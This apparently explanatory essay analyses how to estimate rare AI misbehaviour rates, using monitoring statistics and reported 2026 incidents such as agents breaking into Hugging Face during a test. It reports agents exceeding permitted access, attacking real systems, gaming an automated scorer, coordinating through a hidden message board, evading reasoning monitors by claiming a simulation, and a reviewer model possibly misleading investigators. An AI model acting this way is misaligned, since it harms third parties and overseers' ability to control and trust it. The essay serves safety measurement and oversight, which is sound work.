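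The estimates also depend on the accuracy of graders, especially when the behavior is rare. Suppose a misbehavior occurs in one reply in a million and the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000. Ten million replies would yield about ten real cases and 100 false alarms, so the measured rate would be about 11 times the true rate. A person could check the 110 flagged replies in an afternoon. Missed cases are a worse problem, because finding them would mean reading the nearly ten million replies that weren't flagged. Several of OpenAI's misalignment categories rely on the model's written reasoning to show what it was trying to do, so a model that reasoned less openly could appear to improve without behaving any better.

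Extrapolation also assumes that the tail is smooth, so that the worst queries in a small sample give some indication of what still worse ones would do. A hidden trigger would violate this assumption. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. In a test that never mentions the date, the ten highest scores would reflect only ordinary failures, so the line through them would not account for the trigger. Replayed conversations from 2026 would not contain the trigger either.

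Importance sampling might uncover such a behavior if steering happened to bring it out, but it can't account for behavior it never samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that Angell and colleagues' construction requires already having some examples of the event, and that obtaining them can itself be a rare-event problem. ARC gives an extreme example, a model that outputs a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code) of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

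In the long term, ARC is therefore interested in methods that work from a model's internals and need no example of the failure. Wu and Hilton tried one that splits the model's final internal state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the samples. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, so 65,000 real samples yield more than four billion synthetic ones. The method beat plain sampling but not importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with a new way of sampling internal states. It covers the same range of probabilities, still for single tokens.

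Such methods might expose even a model that deliberately behaves well during tests. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that the model, however good at telling tests from real use, would probably still have a small chance of mistaking one for the other and misbehaving in a test. Billions of samples might not include a single case, but an estimate based on the model's internals could still show that it is much more likely to misbehave than a harmless model. The estimate wouldn't have to be very accurate, because a harmless model would hardly ever carry out a complicated catastrophic plan by accident. The method needs a detector that can recognize catastrophic actions, which ARC says it does not yet know how to build.

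## Rates observed in tests and in real use

The rate of one in a million used so far is an assumption, and most of the misbehavior rates that developers and testers have measured are much higher. OpenAI, for example, found calculator hacking in about one in 2,800 replies by GPT-5.4. Measured rates are higher partly because such studies cannot measure much rarer behaviors. The published figures near or below one in a million come from companies that searched very large numbers of agent runs for serious misbehavior and found little or none.

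### None in tens of millions of runs

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures on the coding agents its staff use. IT Brief UK reports that the company had monitored tens of millions of trajectories (full records of individual agent runs) over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity. Many of those came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to provoke misbehavior. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, where a model steadily works towards a hidden aim.

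"Tens of millions" is vague, so ten million is a cautious figure to use. By the rule of three, zero cases in ten million independent runs puts the rate below 3 in 10 million per run, with 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, but the result excludes a rate of one in a million. At that rate, ten million runs would contain ten cases on average, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 22,000.

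Even a rate just under the ceiling would produce regular cases in a large deployment. If 5 million Codex users each started 20 runs a week, as in the earlier illustration, their 100 million runs would produce up to 30 cases a week. This assumes that the public's runs resemble those of OpenAI's staff.

The moderate alerts are harder to interpret because they include red-teaming. A thousand alerts is a rate of one in 10,000 over ten million runs, or one in 50,000 over 50 million. For the rate in genuine work to be as low as one in a million, all but 10 to 50 of the alerts would have to be red-teaming or false alarms. "Many" could conceivably mean that, but moderate misbehavior was probably more common than one in a million.

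Anthropic also monitored its staff's use of a new model, Claude Opus 5. It found that the model occasionally tried to get around network restrictions or safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous activity) and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. It put the frequency of these attempts below 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The two companies count different things, so these figures can't show whose agents behave better.

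### Seven breaches in 481 million transcripts

OpenAI's count of zero covered only coding work. In July 2026, Anthropic searched its own test records for similar incidents after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the real systems of three organizations in six of the 141,006 runs in which it could have reached the internet.

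All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products.

Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500 runs. Four of the six were repeats of one exercise and attacked the same organization, so the six were not independent. Treating them as independent would give a 95% interval for the rate of about one in 11,000 to one in 64,000. Counting the four as one event leaves three events, and the 95% interval for the rate of such events is about one in 16,000 to one in 230,000.

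The first search was also incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, from runs that also had internet access. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many non-cyber evaluations, training exercises and the logs of subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task). A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

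The four incidents comprise seven runs, and seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. Dividing almost the same set of breaches by the number of runs in the first review gives one in 23,500, a rate nearly 3,000 times higher. Both calculations are correct, but the higher rate is for runs in which Claude could have reached the internet during a hacking exercise, while the lower rate is for nearly everything Anthropic searched, much of which gave a model no reason to attack anyone. The 481 million total also isn't an exact count of runs, because one run can leave several subagent logs.

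### Missed cases and linked runs

OpenAI's ceiling of 3 in 10 million assumes that the monitor misses nothing. If the monitor caught only half of all cases, the ceiling would be 6 in 10 million, and if it caught one in ten, the ceiling would be 3 in a million. OpenAI checked the monitor against interactions that employees had separately reported, and it had flagged all of them. The strength of this check depends on the number of reports. If there were 20 (an assumed figure), the monitor could still miss up to about 14% of such cases. Employees also report only what they notice, so the check is weak evidence that the monitor catches misbehavior that is hard to notice.

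Anthropic tested several of its own monitors on three of the breaches. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behavior reliably. A second type, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have caught the other two breaches but missed this one, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

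The missed case was therefore the one that worried Anthropic most. If monitors tend to fail on the most serious cases, a count of zero is weaker evidence at the highest severity than at a lower one. OpenAI's monitor, which is one of the company's own models, reads actions as well as reasoning. This should help, because reasoning alone is not enough. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that models breaking the rules of a hacking test often did not mention it in their reasoning. When asked afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

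In another of the institute's tests, misbehavior in one run made misbehavior in later runs easier, which undermines the assumption that runs are independent. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had set up. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) adds that its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reused an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public.

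A count of zero can be much weaker evidence when the runs are not independent. If OpenAI's ten million runs came from 10,000 working situations, and each situation triggered serious misbehavior in either all of its runs or none, the monitoring would amount to only 10,000 independent observations. The ceiling would then be 3 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10 million. Real agents are unlikely to be that uniform, and the 10,000 is an assumption, but outsiders can't say how far the true ceiling lies above 3 in 10 million without knowing how varied the work was.

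### Much higher rates in demanding tests

The AISI test in which agents helped one another also produced a high rate, 8.2%. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in late July 2026, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the live internet. The 8.2% rate is almost 2,000 times the rate in Anthropic's first review. If the runs were independent, its 95% interval would be roughly 4% to 15%.

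AISI counted 19 separate actions in those 10 runs, most of them part of one sustained effort by a single agent. In the worst case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and it had not told the agents what they were allowed to do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, because some agents with workable instructions acted the same way. In October 2026, AISI published a further investigation of why Mythos 5 attempted the attack.

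The average of 8.2% also hides large differences between models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took two such actions, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a total of 44 runs, which is consistent with a combined rate of up to about 7%.

In September AISI published results from a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people install. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.5 completed none. The article doesn't give the number of runs, but the percentages would fit 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs per model. If so, the zero for GPT-5.5 rules out only rates above about 6%, so it doesn't establish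 that GPT-5.5 was safer than Sol.

It is debatable whether all of Astra's attacks were unauthorized. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. But when AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on out-of-scope targets.

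AISI's study of cheating covered milder behavior. AISI defined cheating as reaching a goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. That includes attacking the wrong machine, but also just searching the internet for the answer. AISI ran each of five models 475 times, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder lists rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 runs) for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

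In OpenAI's own testing, Sol misbehaved more often than Astra, the reverse of the result in AISI's simulation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as finding that Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work.

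| Source | Behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 1 of 35 runs (2.9%) | Claude Mythos 5: 9 of 43 runs (21%) |
| Help Net Security | Completed supply-chain attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% of runs | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2%; GPT-5.5: none |
| The Decoder | Attempted cheating in AISI's hacking tests | 12.6% of runs | GPT-5.4: 14.1%; Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8% |
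| Socket | Going beyond the authorized target in OpenAI's test | 48% of the time | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Sol's rate varies about seventeenfold across the four rows, although all four tests concern a model exceeding its authority. Some of the variation comes from counting attempts in one test and completed attacks in another, and some is probably chance, since one of the rates is based on a single run out of 35. The rest comes from the situations the testers chose.

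### From a test rate to a deployment rate

As in the earlier example of the administrator's password, a test rate applies only to the kind of situation that the test creates. The rate for all use is the sum of such rates, each weighted by the share of real runs that fall into its situation:

overall rate = sum over contexts of (share of runs in the context × rate within the context)

Suppose that an agent tries to get out of its restricted environment in 1.5% of runs in one kind of test, and that real users put it in a comparable situation once in 100,000 runs. If the agent never does this in any other context, the overall rate is 0.015 × 0.00001, or 1.5 in 10 million. At 100 million runs a week, that makes 15 attempts a week, whereas applying the test rate to every run would give 1.5 million.

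High test rates and OpenAI's count of zero are therefore compatible. An overall rate of 1.5 in 10 million is below the ceiling of 3 in 10 million. At that rate, ten million runs would contain 1.5 cases on average, with a 22% chance of finding none.

Splitting the rate in two also makes it far easier to measure. Estimating a rate of 1.5 in 10 million directly, to within about 20%, would take around 100 cases and so about 670 million runs. Estimating the 1.5% with the same precision takes fewer than 7,000 test runs, and estimating how often the context arises takes ten million records of ordinary use. These records don't have to contain any misbehavior, and a simple search may be enough to find the context. Anthropic's first scan of its 481 million transcripts, for example, searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 1.9% of the transcripts.

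The weakness of this approach is that the test has to reproduce the real context accurately, and small details of the context can change the rate. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 breach from points shortly before harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came last in the context, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A tester would therefore measure a 10% rate of carrying on with the first arrangement and a 60% rate with the second.

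A single run can also be a poor estimate of how often a model misbehaves in the same situation. In one of the breaches, an internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic resampled that run, the model continued the attack in most of the other runs.

Testing can also raise or lower the rate. Models may behave better when they notice a test, and AISI could not rule this out in its study of whether models would sabotage safety research. But a model that believes it is in a simulation may also do things it would avoid in reality. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their rate in a real system might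 therefore be much lower, though Mythos 5 had also said its environment was simulated while it was attacking real systems.

Anthropic considers these behaviors unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In the formula's terms, it expects the context to be rare. That is plausible for public chat, but the context can be much more common elsewhere, such as at a security company that uses the model for authorized hacking all day. The six runs in Anthropic's first review happened because someone had misconfigured a connection, and such mistakes are hard to anticipate when estimating how often a context will arise.

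To estimate completed rather than attempted misbehavior, the formula must also include the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. According to Anthropic, the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three breaches it initially disclosed, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. This is encouraging, but three cases are weak statistical evidence. Even blocking all three is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a safeguard that misses up to 63% of such attempts.

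### Counts without a denominator

Many incidents are reported without an exposure figure, such as the number of runs. OpenAI's August 2026 statement describes a second case, at the testing company Irregular, in which a model broke into a real website during an exercise that was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but it doesn't include how many times the exercise ran. Help Net Security reports that the Australian prime minister confirmed a break-in by an OpenAI agent at the country's Medicare statistics portal, also without giving a number of runs. These cases show that the rate is above zero, but they don't provide enough information to distinguish one in a hundred from one in a billion.

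Public incident databases have the same limitation, and they also differ in what they count as one incident. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm and near-harm from AI, has a single entry under *Supply chains* for the AISI test that involved 10 runs and 19 actions. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), groups Anthropic's breaches at three organizations. Adding up entries from such databases would mix actions, runs and whole episodes.

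A ledger's entries also depend on who was looking. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations in its first disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If Anthropic hadn't searched its own records, those breaches would probably have remained unknown. A company that searches carefully and publishes what it finds can therefore have more entries than one whose models behave worse.

Even with a consistent record of incidents, usage figures are needed to show a trend in the rate of misbehavior. Consumer ChatGPT traffic grew almost sixfold in the year to June 2025. If, hypothetically, reports of some misbehavior in the service had tripled over that year, and users had remained equally likely to report it, the rate per message would have fallen by almost half.

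## When many failures share one cause

Correlation between failures doesn't change how many to expect, but it does change how they are spread over time, and therefore what we can learn from a test or a month of monitoring.

Copies of a language model are likely to fail together. They all run on the same weights, so they share any flaw left by training. Thousands of instances may also use the same system prompt, and a faulty update to it reaches every one. Some agents exchange messages, so one agent can take another's mistake as an instruction.

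### Two services with the same average

Suppose two chat services each handle 2.5 billion calls a day and each average 2,500 misbehaviors a day. In the first service, calls misbehave independently of one another. In the second, calls misbehave only when a certain trigger is present, such as a date or a badly worded change to the system prompt, and this happens on one day in 1,000. On that day, one call in 1,000 misbehaves, which makes 2.5 million misbehaviors, or an average of 2,500 a day over the 1,000 days.

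| | Independent failures | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average per day | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Typical day | 2,400 to 2,600 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the daily count | 50 | 79,000 |
| Worst day in 1,000 | about 2,660 | 2.5 million |
| Chance of 30 days without a failure | practically 0 | 97% |
| Chance of a year without a failure | practically 0 | 69% |

Suppose a developer tests each service with 100,000 calls a day for 30 days, or three million calls in all. For the first service, the test will find three failures on average, and has a 95% chance of finding at least one. For the second, it has a 97% chance of finding none. In the other 3% of cases, the month includes a trigger day and the test finds about 100 failures. A clean test makes the second service look safer than it is, while 100 failures suggest a rate of one in 30,000, which is 33 times too high.

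The rule of three breaks down here. Three million clean calls should rule out a rate of one in a million with 95% confidence, yet the second service has that rate and passes the test 97% of the time. The developer has effectively tested only 30 days, and 30 clean days can't rule out a trigger that appears on one day in ten. Ruling out one day in 1,000 would take about 3,000 days, or more than eight years. Extra calls per day would hardly help, because 5,000 calls on a trigger day already have a 99% chance of exposing the problem. The developer could save time by simulating different days, for example by changing the date given to the model, but this works only for triggers that somebody thinks to try.

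### Effective sample size

Statisticians measure this kind of dependence with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which describes how similar the outcomes are within a cluster. A cluster here is any group of calls that share a possible cause, such as all calls on one day. If p is the average failure rate, and c is the probability that a second call in a cluster fails given that the first one did, then:

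ρ = (c − p) / (1 − p)

If calls are independent, one failure doesn't change the chance that the next call fails, so c equals p and ρ is 0. If each cluster fails completely or not at all, c and ρ are both 1. For very rare failures, p is close to zero, so ρ is nearly equal to c.

The effective sample size is the number of independent calls that would estimate the rate as precisely as the clustered ones. For n calls in clusters of size m, it is:

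effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The denominator is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the total. Each call is correlated with m − 1 others, so even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. In the service with the trigger, a failure on one call means a one-in-1,000 chance of failure on any other call that day, so ρ is only about 0.001. But with 2.5 billion calls in the cluster, the variance increases by a factor of about 2.5 million, and a whole day's traffic is equivalent to about 1,000 independent calls.

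The developer's test had 100,000 calls in each daily cluster, so the denominator is about 101. The three million calls are therefore equivalent to about 30,000 independent ones, which raises the rule-of-three ceiling from one in a million to one in 10,000. Counting days gives the same answer, since a trigger that occurs on one day in ten and affects one call in 1,000 on those days gives a rate of one in 10,000.

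The same correction applies to OpenAI's clean record over ten million or more internal coding runs. The table assumes, as before, 10,000 working situations with 1,000 runs in each, and shows results for different assumed values of the correlation ρ.

| Intraclass correlation (ρ) | Effective number of runs | Highest rate per run not ruled out (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 3 in 10 million |
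| 0.001 | 5 million | 6 in 10 million |
| 0.01 | 910,000 | 3.3 in a million |
| 0.1 | 99,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

These ceilings are approximate, because the chance of a clean record also depends on how failures vary from cluster to cluster. A more basic problem is that the correlation ρ describes how failures occur together, so a record with no failures can't be used to estimate it. The developer has to assume a value or borrow one from a more common misbehavior, which may have different causes.

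### Backups that fail together

Nuclear safety engineers have a similar problem with backup equipment. A power plant may have several emergency generators so that it can survive the loss of one, but a flood or a faulty maintenance procedure could disable them all. The beta-factor model divides each component's probability of failure, Q, into two parts. One part is independent of the other components, and the other comes from causes that disable every component at once. The common share is β, so the probability that all k components fail is approximately:

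((1 − β)Q)^k + βQ

Suppose a company uses three copies of a monitoring model to check every action an agent takes, and each copy misses one harmful action in 100. If the misses were independent, all three copies would miss only one harmful action in a million. If a tenth of each copy's misses have a cause shared by all the copies (β = 0.1, an assumed value), all three miss about one in 1,000. Two copies would do almost as well, both missing about one in 925, and a fourth would add practically nothing, because adding copies doesn't reduce the misses they share. The company would gain more by replacing one copy with a different kind of safeguard, such as a network block that doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

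After n calls without a failure, the rule of three gives a ceiling of 3/n on the independent part of the failure rate. For the common part, n is the number of separate occasions when the common cause could have arisen, which may be far smaller than the number of calls. Testing each monitor separately gives an estimate of Q but no information about β.

The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables every component. This is more realistic for three generators than for a million AI instances, because a trigger may affect only some of the instances. The intraclass correlation covers those partial cases.

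### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining transcripts and messages for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside account of the incident. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

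The events began two months earlier, during training. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking for it in Artifactory, the internal store from which OpenAI's agents download software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, although OpenAI intends its agents to work in isolation in most training and testing. By May 26, agents had used information from the notes to reach the internet without permission. A month later, agents in a cybersecurity test gained administrator access to the store, and on July 4 their heavy use brought it down. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the notes. It also closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on July 7.

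In the test, ExploitGym, each agent has to break into a program by using one particular flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it, some with enough budget to run for days. In some tasks, the flaw can't be used to break in. On July 8, an agent stuck on one of these tasks found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt store and asked for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By July 13, about 1,200 had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

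Most of this work went into cheating the automated scorer. The agents soon found a way to calculate the answers to their tasks. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by the wrong method. Hundreds of them looked for ways to fool this check. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Some ruined their chances on their own tasks so that others could learn from the result.

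The attack grew out of this search, because many agents hoped Hugging Face held information about the scorer. On July 10, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers. The share of agents on the board taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%. The agents eventually ran commands on 41 production machines and copied four private code repositories. Many of their runs ended abruptly on July 12, for reasons Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

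### Why 700 participants are not 700 events

About 95% of the 700 agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face ran on a single internal research model, and almost all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. With so much in common, they did not each need a separate reason to attack, so their participation should not be counted as 700 independent rare events.

OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. A later review by the company found that this training had also rewarded misbehavior. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy it instead and was rewarded. During one training run, agents increasingly explored systems outside their tasks. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. Every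 copy of the finished model inherited whatever this training had taught. Wijk and colleagues were not asked to investigate the role of training, so the evidence for it comes only from OpenAI.

The agents were also in similar situations. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The messages also spread one agent's discoveries and errors to hundreds of others. For example, the mistaken belief about the scorer influenced days of work by agents with many different tasks.

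Tens of thousands of agents started the test and only about 1,200 used the main board, so shared weights alone did not determine which agents took part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. At least one agent recognized the attack as malicious and decided not to join.

These figures give a rough estimate of ρ. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board took part, so if one agent took part, the chance that another on the board did too is about 58%. Assuming such attacks are very rare across all runs, ρ is about 0.58. With m = 1,200, the effective sample size is 1.7, so the whole board counts as fewer than two independent runs. The estimate comes from a single cluster, but any ρ above one half gives the same conclusion.

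Forecasts depend on whether the 700 participants are treated as independent failures or as one event. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI carried out 100 million comparable runs in a year and that this was the only such attack. The average rate is seven participants per million runs either way. If the 700 were independent, there would almost certainly be between 600 and 800 more the following year, assuming the same rate and number of runs. If they were one event, the best estimate is one such event a year, which gives a 37% chance of none the following year. That estimate is very uncertain, because one observed event is consistent, at 95% confidence, with anything from one event in 40 years to five or six a year.

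### Whether it was a one-off

OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that resulted from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Some outside experts also regard the recent incidents at AI companies as one-offs and expect future disclosures to be less severe as controls improve, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, which relays reporting by Axios.

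Several ingredients are much more likely to coincide when one leads to the others. Suppose that each of OpenAI's three ingredients were present in one run in 100. If they were independent, all three would coincide in one run in a million. But if an impossible task made each of the other two 50% likely, all three would coincide in one run in 400. These numbers are made up, but OpenAI did find links between the ingredients. Impossible tasks were a major reason why agents explored their surroundings and found the board, and agents allowed to work for longer were more likely to join it.

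Agents had been creating message boards since May, and several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had a general tendency to do so. "One-off" therefore describes the attack better than the behavior that led to it. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, said that what now feels like an "outlier event" might become much more common (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

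Settling the disagreement requires counting causes as well as incidents. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, including failed attempts, but the article doesn't give the number of distinct causes. A few fixes might prevent most repeats if most of the incidents come from a handful of training flaws, but developers face a much longer job if they come from thousands of unrelated ones.

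### Fixing and noticing a common cause

A common cause has one great advantage for the developer, which is that a single fix can protect every copy. In the example with the trigger, a developer who finds and removes the trigger after the first bad day eliminates the entire average of 2,500 failures a day. If the same failures had thousands of separate causes, each fix would prevent only a few. (The effect on long-run rates also depends on how quickly new causes appear.)

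By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all use and further training of the research model, which took every copy out of use. A less drastic change can also reach every instance at once. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, running models with the instructions and software of its public products could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

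However, the fix has to address the actual cause. When OpenAI rebuilt the package store on July 6, it removed the messages and the known weaknesses but did not change the models' training. thezvi points out in *What Happened* that the models trained with the message board then recreated it in less than three days. METR has proposed that outside investigators check whether misbehavior comes from particular training runs and whether planned fixes address it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Replacing the model may not be enough either. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found access codes and tools that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the store.

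A large cluster should also be easier to notice than scattered failures. A company could overlook 2,500 bad calls among 2.5 billion for months, but 2.5 million on one day would be hard to miss. Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it on July 16, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

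OpenAI was slower, despite having more information. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of its teams had seen activity on the message board in late May. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until July 20, nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident, so a different kind of failure would be a fairer test.

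The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Using the same model as both agent and reviewer means both can fail from the same cause, which makes a high β in the beta-factor model more likely. After the incident, OpenAI recommended using several overlapping safeguards that work independently of one another.

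## Whether a misbehaving instance could do serious harm

A misbehaving instance can do serious harm, such as wiping out a company's network, only if it has the access to do it and the capability to use that access. In the calculation, both are conditional probabilities, which apply once the misbehavior has begun. P(access | misbehavior) is the share of misbehaving instances that have the permissions, tools, connections and computing budget that serious harm would require. (The vertical bar means "given".) P(capability | misbehavior, access) is the share of those instances that could then carry a harmful course through to the end. Then:

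misbehaviors that could do serious harm = N × p × P(access | misbehavior) × P(capability | misbehavior, access)

Suppose a service has 2,500 misbehaviors a day, 2% of the misbehaving instances have the access needed to do serious harm, and 10% of those are capable enough to do it. Then five misbehaviors a day could do serious harm, though some would end before doing any.

The probabilities have to be conditional on misbehavior because misbehaving instances are not a random sample. An agent that works on a server for hours has more opportunities to misbehave than a chat that answers one question, and it also has more access. A survey of permissions across all traffic would therefore underestimate the access that misbehaving instances have. It would also be a mistake to count a restriction twice by including the share of all runs that have an administrator's password in the formula when the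 exposure N already covers only those runs.

A model can also gain more access during a run. Network attackers routinely steal login credentials, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face started in an environment that OpenAI intended to be isolated. A model that is good at hacking can therefore reach more than its original permissions allow.

### Two groups of calls

The average capability of deployed models is the wrong input for this formula, because much of the traffic goes to cheaper models, short chats and accounts without tools, while the strongest models may have the widest permissions. The following example has one group of each kind, and all its numbers are assumed.

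| | Chats | Agents | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a day | 990 million | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Misbehavior rate per call | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 5 million |
| Misbehaviors a day | 99 | 100 | 199 |
| Share with the access and capability for serious harm | 0 | 10% | 0.1% of calls |
| Misbehaviors a day that could do serious harm | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Multiplying the averages gives 199 × 0.1%, or about one potentially serious misbehavior every five days. The true figure is ten a day, about 50 times as many. Chats make up 99% of the calls, so they pull the average capability down to 0.1%, but they produce only half of the misbehaviors. The average should be taken over misbehaviors, not calls, which gives 10 out of 199, or about 5%.

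The size of the error depends on the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If c is the chance that a call has the access and capability for serious harm, then:

average of (p × c) = average p × average c + covariance of p and c

The covariance can also be negative. If the agents in the example misbehaved only once in 100 million calls, the true figure would be 0.01 a day, and multiplying the averages would give a result ten times too high.

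The evidence on whether more capable models misbehave more or less often is mixed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models and found that each company's most capable ones broke the rules of a simulated customer-service job least often. But the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which better models would avoid just by being better at the job. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI found no clear link between capability and unauthorized shortcuts in hacking tests, and attributed the differences between models largely to training. Training for persistence, which the main model in the Hugging Face attack had received, probably makes the covariance between capability and misbehavior positive, because a persistent agent finishes more long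 tasks and is also more likely to keep going when it meets a restriction.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Some of the most direct evidence on capability comes from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a complete attack. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model has to steal data from a protected database in 32 steps, which include exploring the network, stealing credentials and moving between machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

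In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later saved version of the model finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also finished 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had solved before.

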